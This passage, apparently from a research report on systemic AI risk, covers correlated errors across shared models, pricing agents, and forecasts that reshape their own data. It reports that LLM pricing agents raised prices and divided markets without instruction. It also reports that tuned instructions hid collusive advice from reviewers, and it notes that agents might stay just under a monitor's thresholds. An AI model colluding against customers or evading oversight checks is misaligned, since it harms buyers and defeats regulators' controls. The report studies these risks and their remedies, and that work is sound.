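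Even the larger figure understates how bad the worst days can be. A correlation of 0.5 can arise when all 100 users rely on a shared model on a random half of the days and on their own separate models on the rest. All 100 then fail together about once in 200 days, which would essentially never happen if their failures were independent.

### How a better tool can lower overall quality

In these examples, sharing a model concentrates the harm but doesn't change the average quality of decisions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing can also lower the average, even if the shared model is more accurate than what it replaces and there is no unusual failure.

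In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own staff, whose judgement is independent of the other firm's, or using an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both firms use the algorithm, the second to hire gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm uses its own staff instead, they assess the remaining candidates independently and may find someone the algorithm underrated.

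A small example shows how this can go wrong. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to any employer. Rankings follow the Mallows model, one of those that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, in which each wrongly ordered pair of candidates makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. If that factor is 2 for staff and 2.15 for the algorithm, staff put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 59% of the time. Each firm can then expect a hire of the following value:

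| This firm uses | Other firm uses its staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its staff | 1.241 | 1.230 |
| The algorithm | 1.272 | 1.233 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then gets 1.233, less than the 1.241 each would have had if both had kept using their own staff.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that an algorithm with this effect always exists if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice in either ranking must be better on average than the second choice. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm before it chose less accurately. Both conditions hold in many standard models of ranking, but not all. In one common model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and in another, with 15 candidates, firms can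 do better by sharing one. If the algorithm is accurate enough, everyone gains from adopting it.

The losses Kleinberg and Raghavan report are small. In one example, the two firms' hires are worth about 4% less than if both had used people, and in an example with three firms, each firm gets a value of 0.551 instead of 0.552. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. The theory is therefore a good reason to doubt that individually better tools always lead to better decisions overall, but a weak reason to expect a disaster in hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that such a loss could last a long time, because no sudden failure would draw attention to it.

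### How alike the models are

Buying from a different vendor may not fully protect a firm from shared failures, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% of the time on the second. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have produced 33% and 13%, respectively.

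Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more than others, but so did more accurate models. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise treats company and architecture labels as weak evidence of independence, and argues that auditors need to compare how the models behave.

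Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs, then simulated a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used a varied set of language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably poor candidates whom any sensible employer would turn down, so not all of these rejections were mistakes.

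In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) dispute what such measurements mean. They point out that two independent models will often fail together if some questions are harder than others. Suppose each model gets 95% of easy questions right and 25% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Each is then right 60% of the time. Someone who knew only that figure would expect them to be both right or both wrong on 52% of the questions, but they would match on about 77%. When Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty on the same two leaderboards, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative.

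But Jo and colleagues also show that their method can miss a flaw that all the models share. It has to infer which questions are hard from the models' own mistakes, so the questions affected by a shared flaw will look hard. OpenAI's models seemed uncorrelated when analysed alone, and the correlation appeared only as Jo and colleagues added models from other companies.

When every lender wrongly rejects the same applicant, their models may share a flaw, or the case may be hard for any model. The effect on the applicant is the same, but the remedy is different. A differently trained model might correct a shared flaw, but it would probably get a hard case wrong too, so that applicant needs a lender with better information.

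To find the source of the agreement, *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten model families before and after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Each model repeatedly chose between two invented applicants for a job, across 76 occupations. An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. Post-training raised the share of excluded applicants from 5.6% to 17.3%. If each model had independently turned down half the applicants, the share would have been about 1%.

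Most of the increase came from models agreeing about qualifications, which is what employers want. But the models also became more biased against older applicants, excluding 20.1% of those over 40 compared with 14.5% of those under 40. The exact rates may not carry over to real hiring, because the models were small enough to run on one graphics processor and judged short profiles instead of full résumés. The pattern still matters, because the same training that made each model a better judge also made the models reject the same people.

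*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of similarity, examined writing. It gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each. It scored their similarity, with 1 as a perfect match. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, while unrelated answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

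Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated answers are too easy a comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a style, so they typically score about 0.7 for similarity even when they express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so the stricter comparison still shows some convergence. Nobody yet knows whether people's answers would vary more than the models' did, and people might also converge, since "time is a river" is one of the oldest human metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that language models had written most of those they received.

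The hiring and question-answering results matter more for systemic risk than the results on metaphors, because they concern failures that happen together. Similar poems may make culture duller, but they don't cause many systems to fail at once.

### Accuracy, randomness and variety

Developers can make the shared model more accurate, add randomness to its decisions or have users rely on different models.

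Accuracy is the least controversial benefit of shared models. In the simulated job market of Kim and colleagues, employers hired the best people when they used the newest models, even though these models were more alike than a random selection. But if accuracy and agreement rise together, part of the benefit is lost. Suppose an upgrade cuts each of 100 users' chance of failure from 2% to 1% but raises the correlation between their failures from 0.1 to 0.5. The expected number of failures falls from 2 to 1, but the variance rises from 21 to 50 because failures are more likely to happen together.

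Deliberate randomness breaks up the groups, but it also leads to more bad loans. Suppose the ten lenders keep their shared model, with its 5% error rate, but each approves a random tenth of the people the model rejects. A good applicant whom the model rejects now has a 35% chance of being turned down by all ten, so the share of good applicants shut out falls from 5% to about 1.7%. But an applicant whom the model was right to reject also has a 65% chance of getting a loan somewhere. Lenders could make fewer bad loans by limiting random approvals to borderline cases, but this would not help good applicants whom the model had badly misjudged.

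Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, compared several remedies. They had ten agents running on the same small model bet against each other on the answers to questions, and found a correlation of 0.70 between the agents' errors. Dividing the number of agents by the bracketed factor in the variance formula gives the effective number of independent forecasters, N/[1 + (N − 1)r], which is about 1.4 for these ten agents. The market did no better than one agent alone, and using 40 agents didn't help.

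Randomising the agents' answers to different degrees reduced the correlation to 0.45 but made them somewhat less accurate. Giving the agents different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced it from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy. Mixing models from different developers reduced it the most, to 0.40. Even at 0.40, no number of agents would be worth more than 2.5 independent forecasters. These results come from small models on two-choice questions, but they suggest that simple forms of variety help a little and leave the agents far from independent.

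Using a variety of models does not always reduce accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) discusses earlier work showing that many tasks have a large set of equally accurate models that give different predictions for particular people. Ten lenders could in principle each pick a different model from such a set, but they would have to coordinate or at least know what the others had picked.

### Who would pay for variety

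The table of hiring results also shows why firms may not choose variety on their own. If both firms use the algorithm and one goes back to its own staff, the value of its hire falls from 1.233 to 1.230, while its rival's rises from 1.233 to 1.272. The combined value is then higher than in any other arrangement, but the firm that switched is worse off and would also have to pay its staff to do the ranking. A lender is in a similar position, because being rejected everywhere harms the applicant rather than the lender.

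Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that markets partly correct this. If every firm relies on one algorithm, a competitor with new information can find the good candidates the others overlook. They cite a result that when firms are free to choose their ranking tools, selfish choices can at worst halve the total value of the hires, and usually reduce it by much less. An eleventh lender could likewise profit from the 5,000 good borrowers whom the shared model rejects, but only if its own model can distinguish them from the people the ten lenders rightly rejected, who will all apply too.

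The legal scholar Michal Shur-Ofry has proposed that governments adopt multiplicity as a principle of AI governance. Under this principle, AI systems should show users several answers, or at least tell them that others exist, and users should be able to get a second opinion from a different system. This suits chatbots, where a user can compare answers, and part of it is easy to build because a provider could reword requests automatically. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording a request reduced the share of answers with the most common idea from 48% to about 35%, although the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

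Multiplicity helps job and loan applicants less because they do not choose the employer's or lender's model. A second opinion is also less useful if the second system makes the same mistakes. For these cases, Bone and colleagues want regulators to run standard audits that measure how similar different firms' biases are, since a single firm can hardly detect the problem. Existing rules do not require this comparison, although New York City does require employers to have their hiring software audited. Kim and colleagues note that researchers have also barely examined correlations between firms.

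A regulator could start by sending the same test applications to every lender and counting how many qualified applicants all of them reject. This would avoid the dispute over how much agreement to expect from independent models, because it measures the harm directly. The regulator would still need a reliable way to decide who is qualified, and the power to act on a bad result when no single lender has broken a rule.

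### The case for sharing a model

Before promoting a variety of models, a regulator should be sure that sharing them is the problem. Hedden and Raghavan argue that critics have exaggerated the harm of sharing, at least in hiring. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm, and sharing affects only which ten. Separate algorithms can also leave someone without a job if every employer ranks that person second, behind a different first choice.

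Applicants may gain from a shared model. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, people who found jobs got employers they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the top candidates received several offers and could choose. Sharing also reduced the advantage of people with time to send many applications. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made people about seven times as likely to get a job when firms ranked applicants at random, but only about twice as likely when firms shared a model.

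The argument about a fixed number of places is sound for jobs but weaker for loans. A bank that wrongly rejects a good borrower does not have to lend the money to someone else, so a shared error can reduce the number of people who get credit.

Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that discrimination is easier to find and remove when every decision comes from one algorithm. One repair then fixes the problem for every user, whereas ten separate models may need ten investigations. This helps when the harm is slow and reversible, as when a lender can reopen a rejected application, but it helps much less when the damage is done before anyone can write the repair. Kolt and colleagues note that a weakness to one kind of attack can extend to many agents with a similar architecture, so an attacker who finds it may be able to use it against all of them at once. A faulty repair also reaches every user,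 which is one reason for financial regulators to watch critical technology suppliers.

A shared system can combine a variety of estimates. Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates and compared firms that each used their own estimates with firms that all used the average. The shared average produced slightly better hires because every decision drew on all the information. They doubt that anyone would pay to build such a combined model. The model would also leave the correlation between users at 1, so if it failed, it would fail for everyone.

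Hedden and Raghavan find the most compelling objection to monoculture to be that a shared system may stop learning. If the first few recruiters skip a good candidate's profile, a hiring platform may rank it lower, so later recruiters never see it. They tested this with two options of unknown quality and 1,000 people who each picked whichever had done better so far. When everyone saw the same results, a run of bad luck could lead them all to abandon the better option permanently. Society identified the better option more often when people were split into groups that did not share information, because different groups tried different things. Designers can make an algorithm try uncertain options, but each recruiter would have to accept a slightly worse list today so that others could have better ones later.

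## Collusion and instability among interacting agents

Systems that share a model can fail together, but agents can also cause harm when none of them fails, as the onion programs did. The harm often falls on outsiders, such as the customers of firms whose software has stopped competing.

### How two firms can divide a market without a message

Economists often study competition with a model that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. Firms choose how much to produce, and the price depends on their total output. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 10 to make. If two firms each make 30 units, the price is 40, and each firm earns a profit of 30 per unit, or 900 in total. Neither can earn more by changing its own output alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium.

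Suppose the same firms sell two such goods, A and B. They can compete in both, or each can take one good for itself and make 45 units of it.

| What the firms do | Price of each good | Profit per firm | Customers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both make both goods | 40 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| One makes only A, the other only B | 55 | 2,025 | 2,025 |

Customers' surplus is the most buyers would have paid for each unit minus what they did pay, summed over all units sold. When the firms divide the market, the firms gain a total of 450 and their customers lose 1,575.

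The firm that makes A could earn an extra 506 next round by also making 22.5 units of B. But its rival would notice, and if the rival competed in both goods from then on, each firm's profit would return to 1,800 a round. The first firm would then earn 225 less each round than if it had made only A, so after three rounds it would have lost more than it gained. A program told to maximise long-run profit will therefore not make its rival's good. It needs no message from the other program, because it can observe what the rival does from the record of past outputs and prices.

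Reaching this arrangement is harder than keeping it. A firm that leaves B first gives up 900 a round until its rival leaves A. Theory also allows many other stable outcomes, including ordinary competition. Theory shows which outcomes can last but not which one a particular program will reach, as *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) points out.

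### Evidence that software learns to keep prices high

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported that simple learning programs could reach high prices in simulated markets without communicating. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates each action's long-run profit by trial and error. The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that pricing software raised stations' margins only where every local competitor had adopted it. If the software had simply been better at setting prices, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too.

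Language models can do the same with no training for the task. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. The agents' prices quickly rose above the competitive level, although no instruction mentioned collusion, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), which repeated the experiment. Prices rose more when agents were told not to undermine profitability than when they were reminded that a lower price sells more. Fish and colleagues also rewound some runs, added a worry about price wars to an agent's notes and restarted the market. Prices were then higher, which suggests that such worries helped cause the increase.

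Garra's own agents, which ran on the cheaper model DeepSeek-V3.1, colluded less. With the profitability prompt, the final price was above the competitive level in 76% of runs, but above the monopoly level in only about 5%. With the other prompt, the average price was slightly below the competitive level.

Ryan Lin and colleagues (2024) studied a market like the one with goods A and B, except that each firm could make a different good more cheaply. With these costs, their language-model firms divided the market in all ten runs.

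Many older algorithms do compete. Bichler and colleagues paired seven standard learning algorithms in a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. After ten million rounds, 20 of the 21 pairings without the UCB algorithm had settled near the competitive price, while two copies of UCB stayed close to the highest price allowed. Letting software set prices can therefore lead to high prices, but it doesn't always.

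### The Institutional AI experiment

In *Institutional AI* (January 2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested whether rules could stop agents from dividing a market. They used a market designed by Lin and colleagues, in which the price of each good is 100 minus half of total output, and each firm pays 40 a unit to make one good and 50 to make the other. Every round, each agent received up to 30 rounds of market history and its own earlier notes, then chose how much of each good to make.

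The agents worked under one of three regimes:

- **No rules.** The prompt asked each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit.
- **A written prohibition.** The prompt also banned collusion, market division and restricting output, and warned that someone might monitor decisions. Nothing happened to agents that ignored it.
- **Monitored rules with sanctions.** One program checked each round for synchronised changes, outputs that stayed unusually close together, high concentration and specialisation. Another applied a published ladder of penalties: a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, then suspension. A firm could recover its standing by spreading its output across both goods.

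Sanctions make collusion unprofitable when the chance that the monitor acts, multiplied by the cost of the sanction, is at least as large as the extra profit from colluding. In the market for A and B, dividing the goods earns each firm an extra 225 a round, so if the monitor acts half the time, the sanction must cost each firm at least 450.

Each of three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) played against a copy of itself and against the other two. With 15 runs for each of the six pairings, there were 90 runs per regime. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues placed every run in a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), according to how far specialisation and concentration exceeded their levels under ordinary competition.

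| Result | No rules | Written prohibition | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Mean joint profit per run | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Sanctions lowered the mean tier in all six configurations. The written prohibition had mixed effects. Grok-4 Fast improved from 3.20 to 2.40 when it played itself, while GPT-5 Mini got worse, from 2.93 to 3.60.

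The institution had to keep intervening to get these results. It took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total. There would have been far fewer fines if the threat of penalties alone had been enough.

### What the experiment supports

The experiment is good evidence that sanctions can stop these agents from dividing this market. It is much weaker evidence that sanctions protect customers, because the tiers measure who makes what rather than the prices customers pay.

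In this market, two competing firms would together make about 73 units of each good, at a price of about 63. Lin and colleagues' agents often settled on making mostly different goods, each producing about 80 units of one and 5 of the other. That puts 85 units of each good on sale, at a price of 57.50. This would count as severe collusion on the scale, yet customers would pay less than under competition.

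The profits raise the same doubt. Competing firms would together earn about 2,890 a round, so they would need about 28 rounds to earn 79,829, the average for firms with no rules. Lin and colleagues' runs lasted 50 rounds. Unless the runs in *Institutional AI* were shorter than 28 rounds, the firms that supposedly colluded earned no more than competitors would have.

The sanctions also reached the agents as text. Each round, the prompt included a notice of the firm's status, and notices to firms in trouble advised them to diversify and avoid lasting specialisation. The monitor checked for specialisation and concentration, which the tiers also measured. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from clear, repeated advice on how to score well. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to give some agents only the notices and others only the fines.

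Garra tried something close to the second of these in the pricing market. On a scale from 0 (the competitive price) to 1 (the monopoly price), agents given the profitability prompt and no regulation scored 0.57. A warning in the prompt lowered the score to 0.24. Garra also tested a penalty that grew with the accumulated overcharge, taking it from profits without telling the agents, and the score fell to 0.08. The agents' notes showed no clear sign that they had recognised the penalty. This suggests that a financial penalty can work even when agents aren't told about it, although Garra ran only seven trials per condition on one model.

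Written prohibitions can also work better than they did in *Institutional AI*. Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, and prices fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it. The same model divided the market more when Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave it a written prohibition. The two studies used different games, wording and measures, and Keppo and colleagues ran only five trials. Their agents' prices were also close to cost, which suggests that the agents had largely stopped pursuing profit. Few firms would choose such an instruction, and an authority would struggle to check that they were using it.

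The comparison in *Institutional AI* was also somewhat uneven, because the researchers tuned the sanctions in preliminary runs but used one fixed text for the prohibition. They were testing their own framework, and they list its main limits. The two-firm market leaves out contracts, private information and new entrants, and agents might learn to stay just below fixed thresholds. They recommend tests with three or more firms and with agents that can talk to each other.

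The institution is also software that somebody designed. The experiment therefore compares a rule in each agent's instructions with a rule built into the market, rather than design with governance. Enforcing the market rule does require governance, because someone must have the authority to see every firm's output, take its profits and suspend it. The experimenters could do all of this in a simulation, but a vendor that sells a program to one firm cannot.

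*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes three settings by who has authority over the agents: one organisation governs them all, several organisations agree on rules for a shared environment, or agents meet on public infrastructure with nobody in charge. Sanctions on agents could suit an online marketplace that already sets rules for its sellers, but on the open internet someone would first have to create the authority to impose them.

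### Tuning and variety

Firms tune their agents, and doing so for profit can make collusion more stable. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, April 2026) reports an example. Pairs of GPT-5.2 agents sold goods in four simulated markets, and a second language model rewrote their instructions three times based on the results. Tian allowed the second model to give only general advice, with no specific prices or secret signals.

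The agents had priced above the competitive level from the start, and the rewriting did not significantly change total profit. But prices became steadier, and after the third rewrite each agent's profit was closer to what it would earn under a monopoly (p = 0.03). The same pattern appeared in four new markets. The rewritten instructions included advice to follow rivals' prices upwards, keep a stable discount and avoid ties. This advice does not mention an agreement, so a reviewer searching the instructions for signs of collusion could easily overlook it.

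Tian gave both agents the same instructions, and the rewriting model learned from both firms' records. Independent rivals would not normally share instructions or records. The experiment is therefore closer to a software vendor improving one product for competing clients than to two firms each tuning their own agent.

Variety among agents might protect customers if similar agents collude most easily. Keppo and colleagues tested this with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They made an agent patient or short-sighted by changing the time horizon in its prompt.

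| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to rivals' past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

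Differences in the sellers' goals, data and type of algorithm each lowered prices, but a difference in model size barely did. The larger model kept its price high, and the smaller one learned to follow it. Adding sellers lowered prices only once there were at least four.

Mixing providers did not reliably reduce collusion in *Institutional AI*, where agents from different companies divided the market about as much as identical agents did. Variety among agents is therefore a less dependable remedy for collusion than for correlated errors.

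Bichler and colleagues found that the way a firm connects a model to the market also matters. Agents that set one price each round, using a full record of rivals' prices, could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that received a summary and chose a spread of prices every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive level. When the two kinds of agent competed, prices in some markets never settled. One agent set a high price, the other learned to sell just below it, and the first sometimes cut its price briefly to win back customers, though both prices could stay above cost throughout.

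A developer could therefore make collusion less likely by giving an agent summaries instead of full price histories. But the firm that buys the agent profits from high prices, so it has little reason to ask for this change.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Collusion is one of three kinds of failure among agents that Lewis Hammond and colleagues set out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025):

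- **Miscoordination.** Agents that want the same outcome fail to act together, as when two robots in a corridor keep stepping to the same side.
- **Conflict.** Agents with different goals fail to cooperate and leave each other worse off, as in a price war that drives both sellers below cost.
- **Collusion.** Agents cooperate at somebody else's expense.

They also describe seven conditions that make these failures more likely: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, difficulty making commitments, emergent agency and weak security among agents.

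The same behaviour can be good or bad depending on whose interests count. Customers may welcome a price war, at least for a while, and nobody minds when two delivery robots cooperate by taking turns at a doorway. A monitor that punished every sign of coordination would also stop useful cooperation.

Destabilising dynamics like the onion market's can arise in the Cournot market without any collusion. Suppose the four firms selling good A each use a program that chooses the most profitable output, assuming the others will repeat last round's. Under steady competition, each firm would make 18 units. If they all start at 16, each program chooses 21 for the next round. In the following rounds each firm makes 13.5, 24.75, about 8 and about 33 units. After that, they all alternate between making nothing and making 45 units each, and in the rounds when they make 45, the total of 180 pushes the price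 to zero. With only two firms, the same rule quickly settles at 30 units each.

One design fix for these swings is to have every program move only halfway to its calculated output each round. Four firms that start at 16 would go to 18.5, then 17.9, and soon settle at 18. But with seven or more firms, even half a step is too large and the swings do not die out. A developer choosing the step size therefore needs to know how many other programs are in the market and how they react. Extra sellers make collusion harder but make these swings worse.

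Real agents may forecast better than this rule, so the swings may be smaller. Darius and colleagues consider similar problems in an electricity grid, including trading agents that follow one another and make prices volatile. Automated trading also contributed to the 2010 flash crash.

### Testing agents in groups

A program from the divided market, like the onion software, would pass any test that ran it alone. The theoretical companion paper, *Institutional AI: A Governance Framework for Distributional AGI Safety* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), describes such collusion as the result of agents succeeding at their own goals. An evaluator has to run the agents together to see the effect on customers.

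Group tests can also show what causes the effect. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a five-step method. A tester names a risk, proposes the local conditions that might produce it, and checks in a simulation whether they do. The tester then tries remedies in the same simulation and compares the results with evidence from real use. The paper applies the method to herding in a simulated news feed, varying the number of likes on each item separately from its position. If the likes cause the herding, a platform could reduce it by hiding them, while changing the order of the feed would do little.

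A tester of pricing agents could vary what the agents can see, how much they remember, or whether they move at the same time. Such tests would find problems that a review of the model and prompt would miss. They should also include products from several companies, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) does in a market of four firms, each using a different provider's model.

Bichler and colleagues call a full set of experiments infeasible because there are too many combinations of models, prompts, ways of connecting them and possible opponents. Each full-length run by Keppo and colleagues took two to three days of computing. A developer also rarely has access to the agents that its product will meet. A marketplace or competition authority has a practical advantage over any single developer because it could ask every seller for a test copy of its agent.

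The comparison with real markets is currently the weakest step. Keppo and colleagues say that firms have only recently begun to use language models for pricing, so there is little public data on the results. Until more data is available, simulations can show that collusion is possible but not how common it is.

### What authorities, courts and legislatures have done

American enforcers have concentrated on software that competitors share. The best-known case concerns RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords. The US Department of Justice's proposed settlement with the company, published in 2026, targeted the use of competitors' non-public information. Keppo and colleagues think their results support this approach, because prices fell when one agent had less data than the other. But their experiment gave the two sellers unequal amounts of data, so a settlement that restricts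 every client's data equally might work differently.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports further developments in the third quarter of 2026. The department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord, and the District of Columbia won further settlements in its own case. A federal court also let a group of state attorneys general continue their claims against RealPage and three landlords.

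In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a private lawsuit over hotel prices in Atlantic City. The plaintiffs say competing casino hotels gave current, non-public prices and occupancy figures to one pricing platform, knew that their rivals did the same, and nearly always followed the platform's recommendations. The court held that these allegations were enough for the case to proceed, but it did not decide whether they were true.

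Daniel Glad, a senior official in the department's antitrust division, discussed the ruling in September and advised companies to know what data go into their pricing tools, where the outputs go, and whether the tools pool competitors' private information. Glad noted that the government must still prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal case.

Legislatures have also taken up algorithmic pricing, though not always to prevent collusion. Maryland had a ban in force by October 2026 and 24 US states were considering laws, according to The Business Index's *Why 24 US States Want to Ban the Algorithms Setting Your Prices* (2026). That count is not a reliable measure of action against collusion, because "algorithmic pricing" can also mean charging each customer a different price. Law360's *FTC Probes Delta, Uber, Others Over Data-Driven Pricing* describes a federal inquiry into that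 practice, which can harm customers without any collusion between firms.

The European Commission adopted new guidelines on September 3, 2026 about dominant firms that shut out competitors. Under these guidelines, shared pricing algorithms can help show that several firms hold a dominant position together, according to *Article 102 Now Counts the Pricing Algorithm* (2026), an article from the AI-assisted news site The Culled Criterion. This could help the Commission act against firms that use common software to exclude a newcomer, but it would not by itself make their high prices unlawful.

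The approach American enforcers have taken would be much harder to apply to the two firms that sell A and B. The firms could buy their programs from different vendors, share no private data and agree on nothing, yet still charge 55 instead of 40. An authority could look at results instead and investigate whenever rivals stop selling the same goods. But it would need to distinguish firms that avoid competition from firms that specialise because each makes a different good more cheaply, as in the market that Lin and colleagues designed.

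## Feedback from deployed systems into data, behaviour and institutions

Pricing agents learn from their rivals' actions in the previous round, and a forecasting system can also end up learning from the effects of its own forecasts. If buyers see an estimate of a house's price and bid accordingly, the sale becomes data for the next estimate. This loop takes weeks, but loops that run through the text people publish or through institutions may take years or decades.

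### When a forecast changes the outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank expects an applicant to default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. Let θ stand for a model's settings, D(θ) for the data that appear once people act on its forecasts, and ℓ for the loss, a measure of error. Each retraining picks the settings with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model helped to produce:

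θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], for data Z from D(θₜ)

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeatedly retrained models settle on a single stable model if ε < γ/β. The sensitivity, ε, is the most the data can shift when the model's settings change by one unit. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the loss's minimum upward curvature. If the condition fails, retraining may never settle.

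Suppose an outcome equals 100 plus e times the forecast, and each new model forecasts the latest outcome. β and γ are equal when the loss is squared error, so the condition is that e is below 1.

| Round | Forecast (e = 0.5) | Outcome (e = 0.5) | Forecast (e = 1.1) | Outcome (e = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 150 | 100 | 210 |
| 2 | 150 | 175 | 210 | 331 |
| 3 | 175 | 187.5 | 331 | 464 |
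| 10 | 199.8 | 199.9 | 1,594 | 1,853 |

With e = 0.5 the forecasts settle at 200, and with e = 1.1 they grow without limit. In both cases each refit matches the latest data exactly, so a tester who compares a new model with its training data will find nothing wrong. Checking forecasts against the next outcome does reveal an error, but its trend can mislead. When e = 1.1, the error falls from 52% of the outcome in round 1 to 14% in round 10, which looks like progress even though the forecasts are still growing without limit.

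A stable forecast can also do harm. If the outcome is the number of defaults per 1,000 loans, the bank's forecast of 200 is correct, but only 100 borrowers would have defaulted without it. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining satisfies the condition above and still converges to the model with the highest error on the data it produces.

Sudden reactions to a forecast can keep retraining from ever settling. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 when the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever, as the onion programs alternate between crops. Developers can use gentler updates, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists methods that learn from several past rounds instead of only the last. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class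 of learning methods reaches stability, though neither paper guarantees that the stable outcome is good.

### House prices

Zillow, an American property website, publishes an automatic price estimate, the Zestimate, for about 104 million homes. The algorithm uses the listing and sale prices of similar homes, and buyers and sellers can see the estimate before agreeing on a price. *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2023) measured this feedback loop with data from Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. Zillow updated its algorithm three times during 2019, which moved many estimates suddenly for reasons unrelated to local demand. A 1% higher estimate raised the listing price by 0.733%. After listing, a 1% higher estimate raised the sale price by 0.081% for a given listing price.

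Fu and colleagues then simulated 10,000 similar homes and raised the homes' price estimates by 20% on average. Prices jumped but returned to normal after about 60 weekly rounds, because each step passed on only part of the increase it received. Errors on individual homes also partly cancelled out when the algorithm averaged them.

The figure of 0.081 leaves out the effect of the listing price. In the same data, a 1% higher listing price went with a 0.939% higher sale price. If that link is causal, a 1% higher estimate raises the sale price by about 0.75% in total, which is still below 1% but by a much smaller margin.

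The start of the COVID-19 pandemic provided a test outside the simulation by pushing sale prices unexpectedly up in some postcodes and down in others. If the loop sustained errors, these deviations should have lasted or grown, but they disappeared within a few months. This is good evidence that the estimates were not driving a runaway loop in those cities at that time. A stronger response to the estimates would be evidence that the danger was growing.

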